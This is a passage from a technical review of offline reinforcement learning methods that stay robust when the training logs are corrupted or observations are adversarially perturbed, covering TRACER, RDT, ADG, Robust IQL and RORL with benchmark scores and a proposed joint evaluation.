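*Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents TRACER, which keeps Robust IQL's imitation, Huber loss and quantile, and adds a weighting based on entropy. TRACER learns a distribution of possible returns for each transition and multiplies part of the loss by 1/exp(H), where H is the distribution's entropy, a measure of its spread. To test whether corrupted data produce higher entropy, Yang, Wang and colleagues compared 32 corrupted samples with 32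 clean ones in each of 500 batches. The share of batches in which the corrupted samples had the higher average entropy rose over training, though unevenly.

The Robust Decision Transformer (RDT) does not need a Q-function to find suspect samples. It builds on the Decision Transformer, which learns to predict the logged action from the last 20 steps and the return-to-go, the sum of rewards from the current step to the end of the episode. At deployment, the operator enters a high return-to-go, and the model outputs the actions that accompanied such returns in the log. Training uses no value targets, which a wrong next state can distort in methods that learn a Q-function.

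A wrong action in the log is still a wrong label, however. RDT weights each action by

w = exp(−β · d²),

where d is the distance between the predicted and the logged action. With β = 1, an error of 0.5 leaves a weight of 0.78 and an error of 2 leaves 0.02. RDT also predicts rewards and weights them in the same way. The method depends on the network learning the common pattern before it memorises the exceptions, and a correct but unusual action will lose weight too. In the tests of Xu and colleagues, the Gaussian weights contributed more than any other part of RDT.

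### Repairing the log

A corrupted sample with a low weight still contributes to training. RDT goes further and overwrites suspect entries while it trains. It keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of its prediction errors d, and computes for each sampled action

z = (d − μ) / σ.

If z exceeds a threshold, RDT permanently replaces the logged action with its own prediction. It does the same for rewards and recalculates the returns-to-go. The threshold has to be high, because the model would otherwise overwrite correct data with wrong predictions. RDT does not repair states, which have many more coordinates and are harder to predict.

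Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ADG*, fill this gap with diffusion models. A diffusion model learns to remove noise that the experimenter has added to clean data. At noise level k, it receives

xᵏ = √āₖ · x + √(1 − āₖ) · n,

where n is random Gaussian noise and āₖ falls as k rises, and it learns to predict n. Training one on a corrupted log is awkward because the model soon learns to reproduce the corruption as well.

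ADG trains its first model only at noise levels above a minimum k*. The noise there is so strong that corrupted and clean samples look nearly alike, and the model has little chance to memorise the difference. To score each time step, ADG applies this model at level k* to a short stretch of trajectory around the step and takes the squared length of the noise predicted at that step. ADG marks steps with high scores as corrupted, trains a second, ordinary diffusion model on the rest, and uses this second model to clean the marked steps. Any offline method can then learn from the repaired log.

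Both settings involve a compromise. Liu, Yang and colleagues tried minimum levels of 15, 30 and 50, and 30 let the fewest corrupted samples through. The cut-off for marking a step worked well at 0.1 or 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Too little data remained for the second model at 0.05, and too much corruption remained at 0.5.

Liu, Yang and colleagues tried the simpler approach of deleting the corrupted steps. They knew exactly which samples were corrupted, but the agents still did not fully recover, especially on small datasets. The Decision Transformer and RDT failed on trajectories with gaps, so losing the sequence of events was part of the damage.

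ADG's repair depends on neighbouring steps being mostly right, as they are when 30% of readings are wrong independently of each other. If a knee sensor read ten degrees too high throughout the recording, the log would still be consistent, so ADG would probably not correct the error.

### Changing the representation

A network that relies heavily on one input is vulnerable when that input is wrong. RDT reduces this reliance with embedding dropout. Its first layer turns each state, action and return-to-go into a vector of features h, and during training RDT randomly sets some of the features to zero:

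h̃ = m ⊙ h, where m is a random vector of zeros and ones.

The dropout probability is between 0.1 and 0.3. Because any feature may be dropped, the network has to rely on several. Earlier methods masked whole states or single coordinates of the raw input. Xu and colleagues found that this worked less well on corrupted states, which they attribute to masking removing information from trajectories that already contain less of it.

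Robust IQL makes a simpler change to its inputs by rescaling every state coordinate to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, calculated from the logged states and next states together. Normalisation had brought little benefit on clean data in earlier work, but it improved IQL in most of the corrupted settings.

### Scores on the Robust IQL benchmark

Yang, Zhong and colleagues used their standard test on the methods, with c = 0.3 and η = 1. The table shows normalised scores under random corruption, averaged over HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper. The UWMSG and TRACER scores come from Yang, Wang and colleagues, who used the same settings.

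| Corrupted element | Behaviour cloning | EDAC | UWMSG | IQL | Robust IQL | TRACER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | 21.5 | 1.0 | 7.3 | 33.5 | 39.4 | 43.2 |
| Actions | 25.7 | 77.1 | 47.0 | 63.3 | 72.7 | 74.1 |
| Rewards | 23.8 | 15.2 | 52.8 | 59.1 | 70.5 | 70.4 |
| Next states | 23.8 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 18.6 | 57.6 | 56.5 |
| Average | 23.7 | 23.5 | 27.5 | 43.6 | 60.0 | 61.1 |

EDAC, which came second to RORL in the attack experiments on perturbed observations, has the most uneven scores here. It has the best score of any method for corrupted actions but learns practically nothing when states or next states are corrupted. On Walker2d, a corruption rate of 0.1 was enough to cause a sharp drop.

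Robust IQL improves on IQL mainly when next states are corrupted, the problem that the Huber loss addresses. In that setting it scores 78.2 against IQL's 17.7 on Walker2d, and 51.5 against 1.3 on Hopper. When states are corrupted, it gains only six points on average, and on HalfCheetah it scores 27.3, less than behaviour cloning's 33.4. Yang, Zhong and colleagues call corrupted states the hardest case for Robust IQL and attribute the difficulty to the extra shift between the training states and the true ones. This is consistent with the method's design, because the Huber loss corrects for bad targets, but a wrong state is a bad input to the Q-function, the value function and the policy.

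Under adversarial corruption, Robust IQL averages 56.2, IQL 33.1, EDAC 21.7 and behaviour cloning 20.5. Surprisingly, Robust IQL does better when states are corrupted adversarially (52.2 on average) than when they are corrupted randomly (39.4). The attack moves states to where an agent trained on clean data expects low returns. A competent robot may seldom visit such states, so learning the wrong things about them may do little harm. On Hopper, Conservative Q-learning scores 78.0 under this attack and Robust IQL 50.8.

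These scores somewhat overstate how well Robust IQL would work in practice, because Yang, Zhong and colleagues chose the ensemble size, quantile and κ separately for each robot and each corrupted element. On Walker2d, for example, κ is 0.1 for randomly corrupted states and 3 for randomly corrupted rewards. An engineer who does not know which element of a log is corrupted cannot tune a method this way.

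TRACER has since surpassed Robust IQL on this benchmark, but only by 1.1 points. Each setting had four training runs, and many settings had standard errors of several points. TRACER's lead is clearer when all four elements are corrupted at once, where it scores 24.5 averaged over random and adversarial corruption, compared with 20.3 for Robust IQL, 18.3 for IQL and 16.0 for behaviour cloning. If the errors are independent, about 76% of transitions (1 − 0.7⁴) contain at least one, and robust methods lose most of their benefit.

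### Small datasets and whole trajectories

Xu and colleagues made the test harder in two ways. They corrupted stored trajectories, so one bad reading affects two transitions. They also cut the data to 10% of the trajectories for the walking and hopping robots and 1% for three robotic hand tasks. They kept the full datasets for three kitchen tasks, which were already small.

Over these nine tasks, RDT averaged 57.8 under random corruption, compared with 45.1 for the unmodified Decision Transformer, 31.1 for behaviour cloning, 29.3 for Robust IQL and 3.5 for UWMSG. Under adversarial corruption, RDT averaged 54.3 and the Decision Transformer 41.7. RDT improved most on the Decision Transformer when actions were adversarially corrupted (45.3 against 22.1), which is where weighting and correcting the labels should help most. The gain was smaller with randomly corrupted states (53.6 against 46.0),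 which RDT does not repair.

The averages combine very different scores across tasks. With corrupted states, RDT scored 113.8 on a hammering task but 20.3 on Walker2d and 8.3 on HalfCheetah. RDT was the best method on Walker2d, but a robot that scores 20 still walks badly.

The type of network explains only part of RDT's lead. When Xu and colleagues gave Robust IQL's policy the same transformer, Robust IQL scored higher, particularly on the hand tasks, but RDT stayed ahead. The same change did not improve UWMSG, probably because its Q-functions remained the weak point.

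Robust IQL also did poorly on larger datasets, so the small size of the earlier ones does not fully explain its results. Liu, Yang and colleagues ran the methods on the full medium-replay datasets, again stored as trajectories, with randomly corrupted states. Averaged over the three robots, Robust IQL scored 22.7, below IQL (28.1), conservative Q-learning (37.1), the Decision Transformer (42.1) and RDT (46.9). Robust IQL's lead over IQL in the original benchmark therefore depends on errors in states and next states occurring separately. Corruption of stored trajectories is closer to a real sensor fault, so these results are probably the better guide to how the methods would perform on a robot.

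### How much does repair add?

ADG improved every learner that Liu, Yang and colleagues tried. The table gives average scores under random corruption, before and after repair, across 12 tasks. These are the nine tasks from the RDT experiments and the three robots with full datasets.

| Learner | States corrupted | States, actions and rewards corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative Q-learning | 10.6 → 15.4 | 0.9 → 10.2 |
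| IQL | 24.9 → 37.4 | 19.0 → 34.0 |
| Robust IQL | 24.7 → 40.2 | 22.9 → 37.0 |
| Decision Transformer | 45.0 → 58.3 | 32.7 → 41.0 |
| RDT | 51.9 → 57.8 | 51.8 → 55.7 |

When only the states are corrupted, an ordinary Decision Transformer trained on repaired data does better than RDT trained on the corrupted data, and about as well as RDT trained on the repaired data. RDT's special training adds little once the states are repaired, which fits its design, since it mainly handles wrong actions and rewards.

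When all three elements are corrupted, repair cannot replace a robust learner. The Decision Transformer averages 41.0 after repair with ADG, while RDT averages 51.8 without it. Liu, Yang and colleagues write that with ADG the standard methods beat their robust variants in nearly all cases, but this case is an exception. The difference comes mostly from the hand tasks. On the hammering task, repair raises the Decision Transformer's score from 26.3 to 43.3, while RDT scores 113.1 on the corrupted data. Using both defences gives the best average in this setting, 55.7.

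Under adversarial corruption, repair gives the Decision Transformer gains of similar size, from 46.2 to 60.4 with corrupted states and from 47.8 to 54.1 with all three elements corrupted. RDT rises from 51.3 to 57.6 and from 41.7 to 49.3 in the same two settings. The plain Decision Transformer therefore scores higher than RDT after repair in both, which suggests that RDT's advantage with three corrupted elements depends on the kind of noise.

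Xu and Chen (2025) observe that even robust methods fail on corrupted states. In *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, they improve both IQL and Robust IQL by changing only the optimiser.

Newer scores are hard to compare with these. In *Drift Q-Learning*, Houssaini, Danesh and colleagues (2026) used tasks from a different benchmark, OGBench, and replaced 20% to 40% of the actions with random ones during data collection. Their method, DriftQL, keeps its actions close to the logged ones while favouring those with high estimated values. It did best at every corruption level on a task with a robot arm and a cube. On a maze task, an older method, ReBRAC, did better at the milder levels, and DriftQL led only at 40%. If the robot carried out the random actions, the log is an accurate record of partly random behaviour, which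 is easier to learn from than a log with false entries.

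## What happened when the same agents faced both threats?

Only one published experiment appears to have exposed the same offline agents to both threats. Xu and colleagues trained agents on corrupted data and then perturbed their observations at test time. The Robust Decision Transformer (RDT) kept working, while Robust IQL and the plain Decision Transformer got markedly worse as the perturbations grew. RORL failed, although it was the only one of the four designed for perturbed observations.

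Xu and colleagues conclude that RDT can handle both threats and that RORL failed because of data corruption. The evidence supports the first conclusion better than the second.

### The joint experiment

Xu and colleagues used random noise at a scale of 1 to corrupt 30% each of the states, actions and rewards in the stored trajectories at the same time. After training, they tested the agents at perturbation radii of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. In their standard procedure, each agent runs for 10 episodes of up to 1,000 steps, and every result is an average over four training runs.

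They used random noise and an "Action Diff" attack, which draws 50 random readings from the box around the true state and shows the agent the reading ŝ that maximises

‖μ(s) − μ(ŝ)‖²,

where μ(s) is the action that a separately trained IQL policy takes in state s.

The tasks were the kitchen and robotic hand tasks from the earlier RDT experiments. Most of the logs are small. One kitchen log has 3,680 transitions from 19 trajectories, while the other two have 136,950 each. Each hand log has 10,000 transitions from 50 expert trajectories.

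Xu and colleagues present the results as curves and describe them without giving scores. RDT stayed stable even at a radius of 0.5. They then repeated the test on logs in which only the states, only the actions or only the rewards were corrupted. RDT again did best on both groups of tasks.

Another experiment gives an idea of where the curves start. Liu, Yang and colleagues trained three of the four methods and conservative Q-learning (CQL) on the same tasks with the same nominal corruption, then tested them with true observations. The table shows average scores before and after they repaired the logs with ADG, their diffusion-based method. The last column covers the full HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d logs, which were not part of the joint experiment.

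| Learner | Kitchen | Robotic hand | Walking and hopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 2 → 5 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 25 |
| Robust IQL | 12 → 36 | 55 → 62 | 19 → 34 |
| Decision Transformer | 36 → 39 | 32 → 43 | 44 → 50 |
| RDT | 49 → 46 | 87 → 92 | 45 → 48 |

On the hand tasks, RDT leads the Decision Transformer by 55 points even when observations are unperturbed, so much of its lead in the joint experiment probably comes from learning better from corrupted data. Its curve also stays fairly flat while the others fall, which is the evidence that it resists perturbed observations too.

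Training on the corrupted logs could have prepared the agents for noisy observations, since 30% of the logged states carried noise drawn from the same kind of distribution as the test noise. But RDT also did best in the runs where only actions or only rewards were corrupted, so its lead does not depend on training with noisy states. Xu and colleagues did not report how RDT performs with perturbed observations after training on an entirely clean log.

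It is also unclear how large a radius of 0.5 is. Yang, Bai and colleagues attacked RORL with radii of up to 0.3 standard deviations. Xu and colleagues normalised states for training, but their definition of the perturbation does not mention standard deviations. If they perturbed the raw readings, 0.5 would be a large error for a joint angle that normally varies by 0.1 but a small one for a reading that varies by 5.

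### Did data corruption cause RORL's failure?

At a perturbation radius of 0, the training data is corrupted but the test-time observations are unaltered, so an agent's failure there comes from its training. The corruption may not be the cause, however. RORL might also have failed on these tasks after training on clean data, and Xu and colleagues do not report that test. They also leave RORL out of all their score tables.

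Methods related to RORL do badly on these tasks for reasons other than corruption. In the table above, repairing the walking and hopping logs raised CQL's score from 0 to 25, so corruption caused at least part of its failure there. On the hand tasks, CQL scored 0 before and after repair, while Robust IQL reached 62 on the same repaired logs. CQL is only a rough stand-in for RORL, because it uses a different form of pessimism and has no large ensemble.

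UWMSG is more similar in one respect, since it trains ten Q-functions and chooses actions by their estimated value. Xu and colleagues ran it with randomly corrupted rewards, one of the two kinds of corruption it was designed for. It averaged 51.3 on the full walking and hopping logs but only 9.4 on a tenth of the data with the same corruption rate and scale, which shows how much the amount of data matters. On the kitchen tasks, it scored exactly 0 in all nine combinations of task and corrupted element, and on the hand tasks it never scored above 0.4.

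Expert data can also be difficult for this family of methods. SAC-10, which RORL extends, scored 1.1 on Hopper and 1.2 on Walker2d with clean expert data. An expert's log contains few mistakes, so it gives the Q-functions little information about bad actions. RORL overcame this, scoring 112.8 and 115.4 on the same datasets. It also did well on half of the hand datasets in its original tests, but those tests used full datasets, while the hand logs in the joint experiment contained 1% of the data.

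The way Xu and colleagues set up RORL could also have affected its results. They list hyperparameters only for RDT, so RORL's training radii on these tasks are unknown. They trained their other temporal-difference baselines for one million steps, and if they did the same for RORL, it had a third of its usual training.

However, there is good evidence that corruption alone can make a method like RORL fail. EDAC, another ensemble method, averages 83 on the clean medium-replay logs of the three walking and hopping robots, but it averaged 0.65 when Yang, Wang and colleagues corrupted all four elements of those logs at the usual rate and scale. The logs are large and EDAC learns well from them when they are clean, so neither the size of the data nor the difficulty of the task explains the drop. RORL scores 85 on the same clean logs and would probably fail on the corrupted ones too, but there seems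 to be no published score for it there.

Xu and colleagues' explanation is therefore plausible, but their experiment does not establish it, because RORL may have failed on these tasks both because the log was too small and because it was corrupted. Its failure also leaves open whether smoothing still works after training on corrupted data. If an agent cannot open a cupboard with correct readings, false readings can hardly lower its score, so a flat curve near zero would not be a sign of robustness.

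### How strong was the attack?

An adaptive attack uses the policy of the agent under test and takes its defence into account. A transferred attack is built using another agent, in the hope that it will also work on the one under test. Yang, Bai and colleagues used adaptive attacks against RORL. The Action Diff attack in the joint experiment is transferred, because it uses the same IQL policy to choose false readings for every agent.

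Suppose the attacker can choose between two readings. Reading A changes the IQL policy's action by 0.4 and RDT's by 0.05, while reading B changes them by 0.1 and 0.5. The transferred attack uses A because it changes the IQL policy's action more. An adaptive attack would use B, which changes RDT's action ten times as much as A does. A good score under a transferred attack therefore shows only that an agent resists those particular readings, and its score under the worst readings in the box could be much lower.

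The transfer may also have been unfair to Robust IQL. Its policy resembles the attacker's, since both come from IQL and both act on a single observation. False readings chosen to confuse an IQL policy are therefore more likely to confuse Robust IQL than RDT, which looks at the last 20 steps. RDT also held up under random noise, which is a fairer comparison because the noise does not depend on any policy.

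Random noise is a weak test, though, especially with many sensors. Suppose a motor command depended equally on all 60 coordinates of a kitchen state, each adding its error with a weight of 1 or −1. An attacker could choose the signs of the errors so that they all add up, changing the command by 60ε. Random errors mostly cancel, and their typical effect is ε · √(60/3), or about 4.5ε. The most damaging of 50 random readings would change the command by about 11ε, less than a fifth of the worst case. An attacker could find the worst case for this policy with one gradient step.

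Searching with gradients also makes a large difference against real policies, which are less simple. On Walker2d, it lowered RORL's average under the action-difference attack by 34 points compared with choosing from 50 candidates. Xu and colleagues did not use gradients at test time. They also left out the lowest-value attack, whose gradient version hurt RORL more than any other.

An adaptive attack on RDT would have to account for its memory, perhaps by using several false readings in a row to set up one bad action. The attacker would also need a separate Q-function for the lowest-value attack, because RDT does not have one. A researcher with access to the network and the simulator could easily overcome both obstacles. Until someone tries, RDT's stability at 0.5 is evidence only that it can withstand noise and a fairly mild attack. This covers many sensor faults but not a determined attacker.

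### Tuning for a known type of corruption

The agents may also have benefited from knowledge that a real user would lack, because Xu and colleagues chose RDT's settings separately for each group of tasks and each corrupted element. On the hand tasks, the coefficient β, which controls how sharply RDT reduces the weight of suspect actions, is 10 when actions are corrupted and 0.1 when states or rewards are. A logged action that differs from the prediction by 0.5 keeps 8% of its weight at β = 10 and 98% at β = 0.1. A user who did not know that the actions were corrupted could easily pick the lower value and train on them at almost full weight.

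RDT's data correction also depends on knowing which element of the data is corrupted. In the experiments with a single corrupted element, Xu and colleagues let RDT overwrite actions or rewards only when that element was the corrupted one. This removes the risk of replacing correct entries with wrong predictions. They do not state which settings they used when all three elements were corrupted, as in the main joint experiment.

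RDT needs less tuning than Robust IQL, which Yang, Zhong and colleagues tuned for each robot and each element. For RDT, Xu and colleagues used one group of settings for all three hand tasks and another for all three kitchen tasks, and kept almost the same values for adversarial corruption. ADG's tuning is closer to what a user could do, because Liu, Yang and colleagues used the same noise level, cut-off and window length for every task. The user still has to decide whether to repair only the states or all three elements.

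RORL was also tuned for a known threat, with much smaller training radii for tests with true observations than for tests under attack. An engineer cannot train separate robots for when the sensors work and when they fail, so a test of both threats should use the same trained agent throughout.

### Other work that comes close

No other paper from 2024 to 2026 appears to combine a corrupted offline log with perturbed observations at deployment, though several come close. Yang, Wang and colleagues write that methods for test-time robustness cannot handle corrupted training data. But they tested EDAC and other general offline methods, not RORL, and evaluated every agent in a clean environment.

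*Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* covers corruption at two stages of training. An agent first learns from a corrupted log and then continues learning online from corrupted experience. Because the agent can still adjust its policy during the second stage, this does not test how a deployed agent with a fixed policy handles perturbed observations.

Xu and Chen added an optimiser to IQL and Robust IQL that searches for network weights at which the loss stays low when the weights change slightly. A policy with such weights can still react sharply to a small change in an observation, so these agents' good results on corrupted data do not show how they would behave with a faulty sensor.

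Diffusion models offer the most direct way to run a combined test. Liu, Yang and colleagues point to DMBP, an earlier method that uses a diffusion model to clean up observations at deployment but needs clean training data. Someone could repair a corrupted log with ADG and train DMBP on the result. Each threat would then have its own defence, although any errors ADG missed would also affect what DMBP learns to treat as a normal observation.

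The combined disturbances in the *RobustRLlib* tests all occurred at deployment.

### The missing test

To find out whether the two threats make each other worse, a researcher would need four scores for each method. Here is what they might look like for one agent, with invented numbers:

| | True observations | Perturbed observations |
|---|---|---|
| Clean log | 80 | 55 |
| Corrupted log | 60 | 20 |

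Corruption alone costs this agent 20 points and perturbation alone costs it 25. If the losses simply added up, the agent would score 80 − 20 − 25 = 35 when facing both. It scores 20, so another 15 points are lost to the interaction between the threats. In general, the interaction is

I = S(both) − S(corruption only) − S(perturbation only) + S(neither),

which here gives 20 − 60 − 55 + 80 = −15. A result near zero would mean that each threat does about the same damage whether or not the other is present. An engineer could then choose a defence for each and test them separately.

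The joint experiment fills only the bottom row, with a score for corruption alone at a radius of 0 and scores for both threats at larger radii. Yang, Bai and colleagues filled the top row for RORL, but they tested it on walking and hopping robots. The two papers' results cannot be combined into a single grid, because a difference between the rows could come from the change of task.

The formula can wrongly suggest that the threats partly cancel out when an agent has failed completely. Suppose another agent scores 80 with neither threat, 60 with perturbation only, 2 with corruption only and 1 with both. The interaction is 1 − 2 − 60 + 80 = 19 because the corruption has destroyed the policy and left the perturbation almost nothing to damage. RORL's results on the kitchen and hand tasks could easily look like this. A milder corruption rate, such as 5% or 10%, would be more informative for such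 a method.

The answer also depends on how one expects separate losses to combine. In the first example, corruption alone leaves the agent with 75% of its score, and perturbation alone leaves it with 69%. If each threat took a fixed share of the score instead of a fixed number of points, the expected score would be about 41 and the shortfall 21. Researchers should choose one rule before running the test and report all four scores so that readers can apply the other.

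Four training runs per score would probably be too few. Across four runs with corrupted states, Robust IQL's scores on the hammering task had a standard deviation of 12.6, so their mean had a standard error of 6.3. If all four scores in the grid were that uncertain and independent, the standard error of the interaction would be 12.6, and an effect of 15 points could be due to chance. Testing the same trained agents with both true and perturbed observations would help, because some of the variation between training runs would cancel out.

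There is no published comparison of RORL and RDT under both threats on a task where RORL is known to work. Walker2d's full medium-replay dataset would be a good place to start. RORL scores 90.4 on it when it is clean, and RDT scores 53.4 when 30% of the states are corrupted, so a drop in either method's score would be visible. The test should corrupt stored trajectories, as the joint experiment did. Xu and colleagues leave robustness improvements on robots like Walker2d to future work, which could mean that they had not tested RDT there under perturbed observations, or that they had and saw little benefit.

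The researcher would fix each method's settings in advance, using other tasks, and keep them the same whichever element was corrupted. The attacker would have access to each agent's network and run gradient searches from many starting points. Since gradients can mislead an attacker when a network's output is uneven, the attacker should also try random candidates and perturbed observations that worked against other agents. Each agent's score would be its lowest return under any of the attacks. The perturbation radii should include values between 0.05 and 0.15, where smoothing has protected CQL, as well as the 0.3 and 0.5 used in the joint experiment.

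## Why does smoothing a policy not repair a corrupted dataset?

RORL's formulas give good reason to expect that smoothing alone does little for an agent trained on a corrupted dataset. The smoothing loss for the Q-functions depends only on δ = Q(ŝ, a) − Q(s, a), the difference in value of the same action in two neighbouring states, which includes neither the logged reward nor the logged next state. If every estimate is 30 points too low, δ is the same as if every estimate were right. The policy's smoothing loss does not measure performance either, since a robot that applies zero torque in every state has a perfectly smooth policy but does not move forward.

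Smoothing penalises a policy for changing its output between similar observations, but it does not penalise wrong outputs. This is enough against perturbed observations, where the dataset is correct and the harm comes from how much the policy's output changes between the true observation and the false one. When the dataset is corrupted, the Q-function learns from wrong values, and smoothing the policy does not correct them.

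### A smooth function with the wrong value

Suppose a log contains ten copies of one transition with a correct value target of 100, and corruption turns three of the ten targets into 1. The squared error is smallest at the mean,

(7 × 100 + 3 × 1) / 10 = 70.3.

If a Q-function equals 70.3 in this state and everywhere in the box around it, its smoothing loss is zero even though its value is wrong by 29.7.

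The Huber loss in Robust IQL gives a different estimate. With κ = 1, each of the seven correct targets pulls the estimate q up with a strength of 100 − q. Each of the three false targets pulls it down with a strength of 1, however far away it is. These pulls balance when 7 × (100 − q) = 3, so q settles at about 99.6. The table gives the result for other numbers of false targets.

| False targets out of ten | Squared error settles at | Huber loss settles at |
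|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.1 | 99.9 |
| 3 | 70.3 | 99.6 |
| 4 | 60.4 | 99.3 |
| 6 | 40.6 | 1.7 |

The Huber loss relies on most targets being correct, and with six false targets it does worse than the mean. A function that is flat at any of these values has no smoothing loss, so adding smoothing would not change either column. RORL's ensemble would not help either, because all ten Q-functions would settle at 70.3 and the penalty for disagreement would be zero.

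The theory that Yang, Bai and colleagues developed for RORL leads to the same conclusion for a whole dataset. They study a simplified version in which Q(s, a) = φ(s, a) · w, where φ is a fixed vector of features and w a vector of weights. Leaving out the penalty on unfamiliar states and actions, the best weights are

w = (Σ φφᵀ + D)⁻¹ · Σ φy.

Here y is the value target of each transition, and smoothing adds the matrix D, which is built from the differences φ(ŝ, a) − φ(s, a). The targets appear only in the last sum, which smoothing does not change.

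When the features are the state's coordinates, D is approximately (mε²/3) · I, where m is the number of transitions and I is the identity matrix. This is a ridge penalty, which shrinks the weights towards zero. With a single normalised coordinate, it multiplies the weight by 1 / (1 + ε²/3). At ε = 0.03, the radius RORL used for its Q-functions on Walker2d under attack, this factor is 0.9997, so correct and false targets both lose 0.03% of their influence.

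Q-function smoothing has even less influence in the full algorithm, which multiplies the smoothing loss by 0.0001. In the ten-copy example, an estimate of 100 differs from a false target by 99, which adds 9,801 to the squared error. The Q-value would have to rise by about 11,000 within the box for the smoothing loss to add as much.

### Rewards and next states

A false reward spreads through the value targets. If corruption changes a reward from 3 to −24, the target for that transition drops by 27. If the Q-function fits this target and the error passes back reduced only by discounting, the value of a state 100 steps earlier drops by 27 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 10. The smoothing loss does not correct this error, because it compares a state with slightly altered versions of itself, while the error passes from each state to the one before it in the trajectory. Yang, Zhong and colleagues suspect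 that this accumulation of errors explains why several methods get worse partway through training on corrupted data.

Random rewards also shift the average. The standard test replaces 30% of the logged rewards with random numbers that average zero, so if the true reward is always 3, the logged average is 2.1. With γ = 0.99, the value falls from 300 to 210, and a function that equals 210 everywhere has no smoothing loss. This shift alone would not mislead the policy, because it reduces the value of every course of action by the same 30%. The harm comes from the scatter of the false rewards, which have a standard deviation of about 17.

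Smoothness offers some protection against a false next state. The target contains V(s′), and if V changes gradually, a next state close to the true one has nearly the same value. But the standard corruption moves each coordinate by up to a full standard deviation. A value function that changes by 1 point over 0.03 standard deviations can change by 33 points over a full one. Training could make V flatter, but eventually its estimates would be too similar to distinguish an upright robot from a falling one.

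### Actions and states

When a logged action is false, the recorded outcome came from a different set of torques. RORL's value smoothing cannot reveal this mismatch because it compares the same action in two states rather than two actions in the same state. It also gives the false action a similar value in nearby states. If the policy is also trained to imitate the logged actions, as IQL's is, it learns to copy the false action, and policy smoothing extends that behaviour to nearby states.

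RORL normally chooses actions by their estimated value instead of copying them from the dataset, which may make false actions less harmful. EDAC, which also chooses by value, coped well with randomly corrupted actions, but its score fell from 77.1 to 33.4 when Yang, Zhong and colleagues made the corruption adversarial. This is probably because random errors partly cancel across similar transitions, while adversarial errors push the value estimates in a consistent direction.

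The smoothing radius matters most for corrupted states. The larger of RORL's radii on Walker2d is 0.07, and the chance that the standard test leaves all 17 coordinates of a corrupted state within that distance of their true values is 0.07¹⁷, or about 2 × 10⁻²⁰. The box around a corrupted state therefore almost never contains the true state, so RORL smooths the policy and penalizes unfamiliar actions around a state the robot may never have been in.

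A radius of 1 would bring the true state back inside the box, but it would also train the policy to apply similar torques in postures that need very different ones.

### Was smoothing the reason RORL failed?

RORL failed after training on corrupted data in the joint experiment, and Xu and colleagues attribute this to the corruption. Even if they are right, smoothing may not have contributed to the failure. RORL also has a pessimistic ensemble and a policy that chooses actions with the highest estimated values, and both can fail on a corrupted dataset without any smoothing.

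The best evidence about the ensemble comes from tests of EDAC and MSG, another ensemble method. Yang, Zhong and colleagues trained both on "medium-expert" logs, which mix expert trajectories with those of a half-trained policy, and randomly corrupted one element at a time. Even with expert trajectories in the data, EDAC averaged 19.4 and MSG 7.6, while behaviour cloning averaged 69.3 and IQL 81.5.

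A calculation shows how taking the lowest estimate can cause this. Suppose that wherever the next state is false, the Q-functions' estimates are normally distributed around the correct value with a standard deviation of 15. The lowest of ten estimates is then about 23 points too low on average, while the lowest of two is about 8.5 too low. If 30% of next states are false, the reward is always 3 and γ is 0.99, these underestimates accumulate from target to target until a state worth 300 is valued at about −385 with ten Q-functions and 49 with two. Real ensembles will not disagree by a constant amount, but the example shows how a larger ensemble can do more harm on a corrupted log, even though it made RORL more robust to perturbed observations.

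The policy could be at fault as well, since IQL failed without its imitation step, although it had neither smoothing nor a large ensemble.

The easiest way to separate these causes would be to train RORL on the same corrupted log without its smoothing losses. If it still failed, its other features would be enough to explain the failure. To find out whether smoothing helps or harms an agent that can learn from such a log, a researcher would still need to add smoothing to a method that already performs fairly well on one, such as IQL. The Decision Transformer would be an even more informative test of policy smoothing, because it has no Q-function or value targets.

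Yang, Bai and colleagues built smoothed versions of IQL and EDAC but trained them only on clean data. On the AntMaze datasets, smoothed IQL averaged 64.0 and plain IQL 63.0. The researchers suggest that smoothing helps when rewards are rare because it spreads value from one state to its neighbours. Smoothing would presumably also spread the value of a false reward.

AntMaze would be a good place to run the missing comparison. When Yang, Zhong and colleagues corrupted 20% of the rewards in four of its datasets, IQL averaged 5.6 and Robust IQL 33.0. If smoothing could deal with false rewards, smoothed IQL should close part of that gap. The AntMaze version of RORL would also be worth testing, because each of its Q-functions learns from its own target instead of the shared minimum, and its policy copies logged actions for part of the training. If this version withstood corruption and the standard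 one did not, smoothing would be unlikely to be the cause of the standard version's failure.

### A related experiment with a different kind of smoothness

The optimiser that Xu and Chen added to IQL and Robust IQL is also a form of smoothing, but over the network's weights instead of its inputs. At each training step, it moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that increases the loss most, calculates the gradient there and uses it to update the original weights.

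The table shows average scores on HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper, with either the states alone or the states, actions and rewards corrupted.

| Corruption | IQL | IQL with the new optimiser | Robust IQL | Robust IQL with the new optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 34.5 | 44.4 | 34.0 | 39.5 |
| Adversarial | 22.5 | 36.0 | 38.2 | 40.1 |

IQL improved in all twelve settings and Robust IQL got worse in four, although Xu and Chen describe the gains as consistent. They averaged each score over only three training runs and chose ρ separately for each robot, method and type of corruption (random or adversarial).

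This optimiser would not solve the ten-copy example, because if the only weight is the estimate q, the worst squared error within a distance ρ of q is still smallest when q is 70.3. The optimiser's benefit must come from how a large network generalises, perhaps because it makes individual false samples harder to memorise.

The gains also depended on which network Xu and Chen smoothed. On HalfCheetah with randomly corrupted states, Robust IQL scored 26.0 with the ordinary optimiser and 29.0, averaged over several values of ρ, when they applied the new optimiser to the value function V. Applying it only to the Q-functions or only to the policy lowered the score. These results suggest that some kinds of smoothing can help on a corrupted log and that smoothing the wrong network can hurt, but Xu and Chen did not test false next states, the type of corruption that distorts value targets most.

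### Errors that smoothing can dilute

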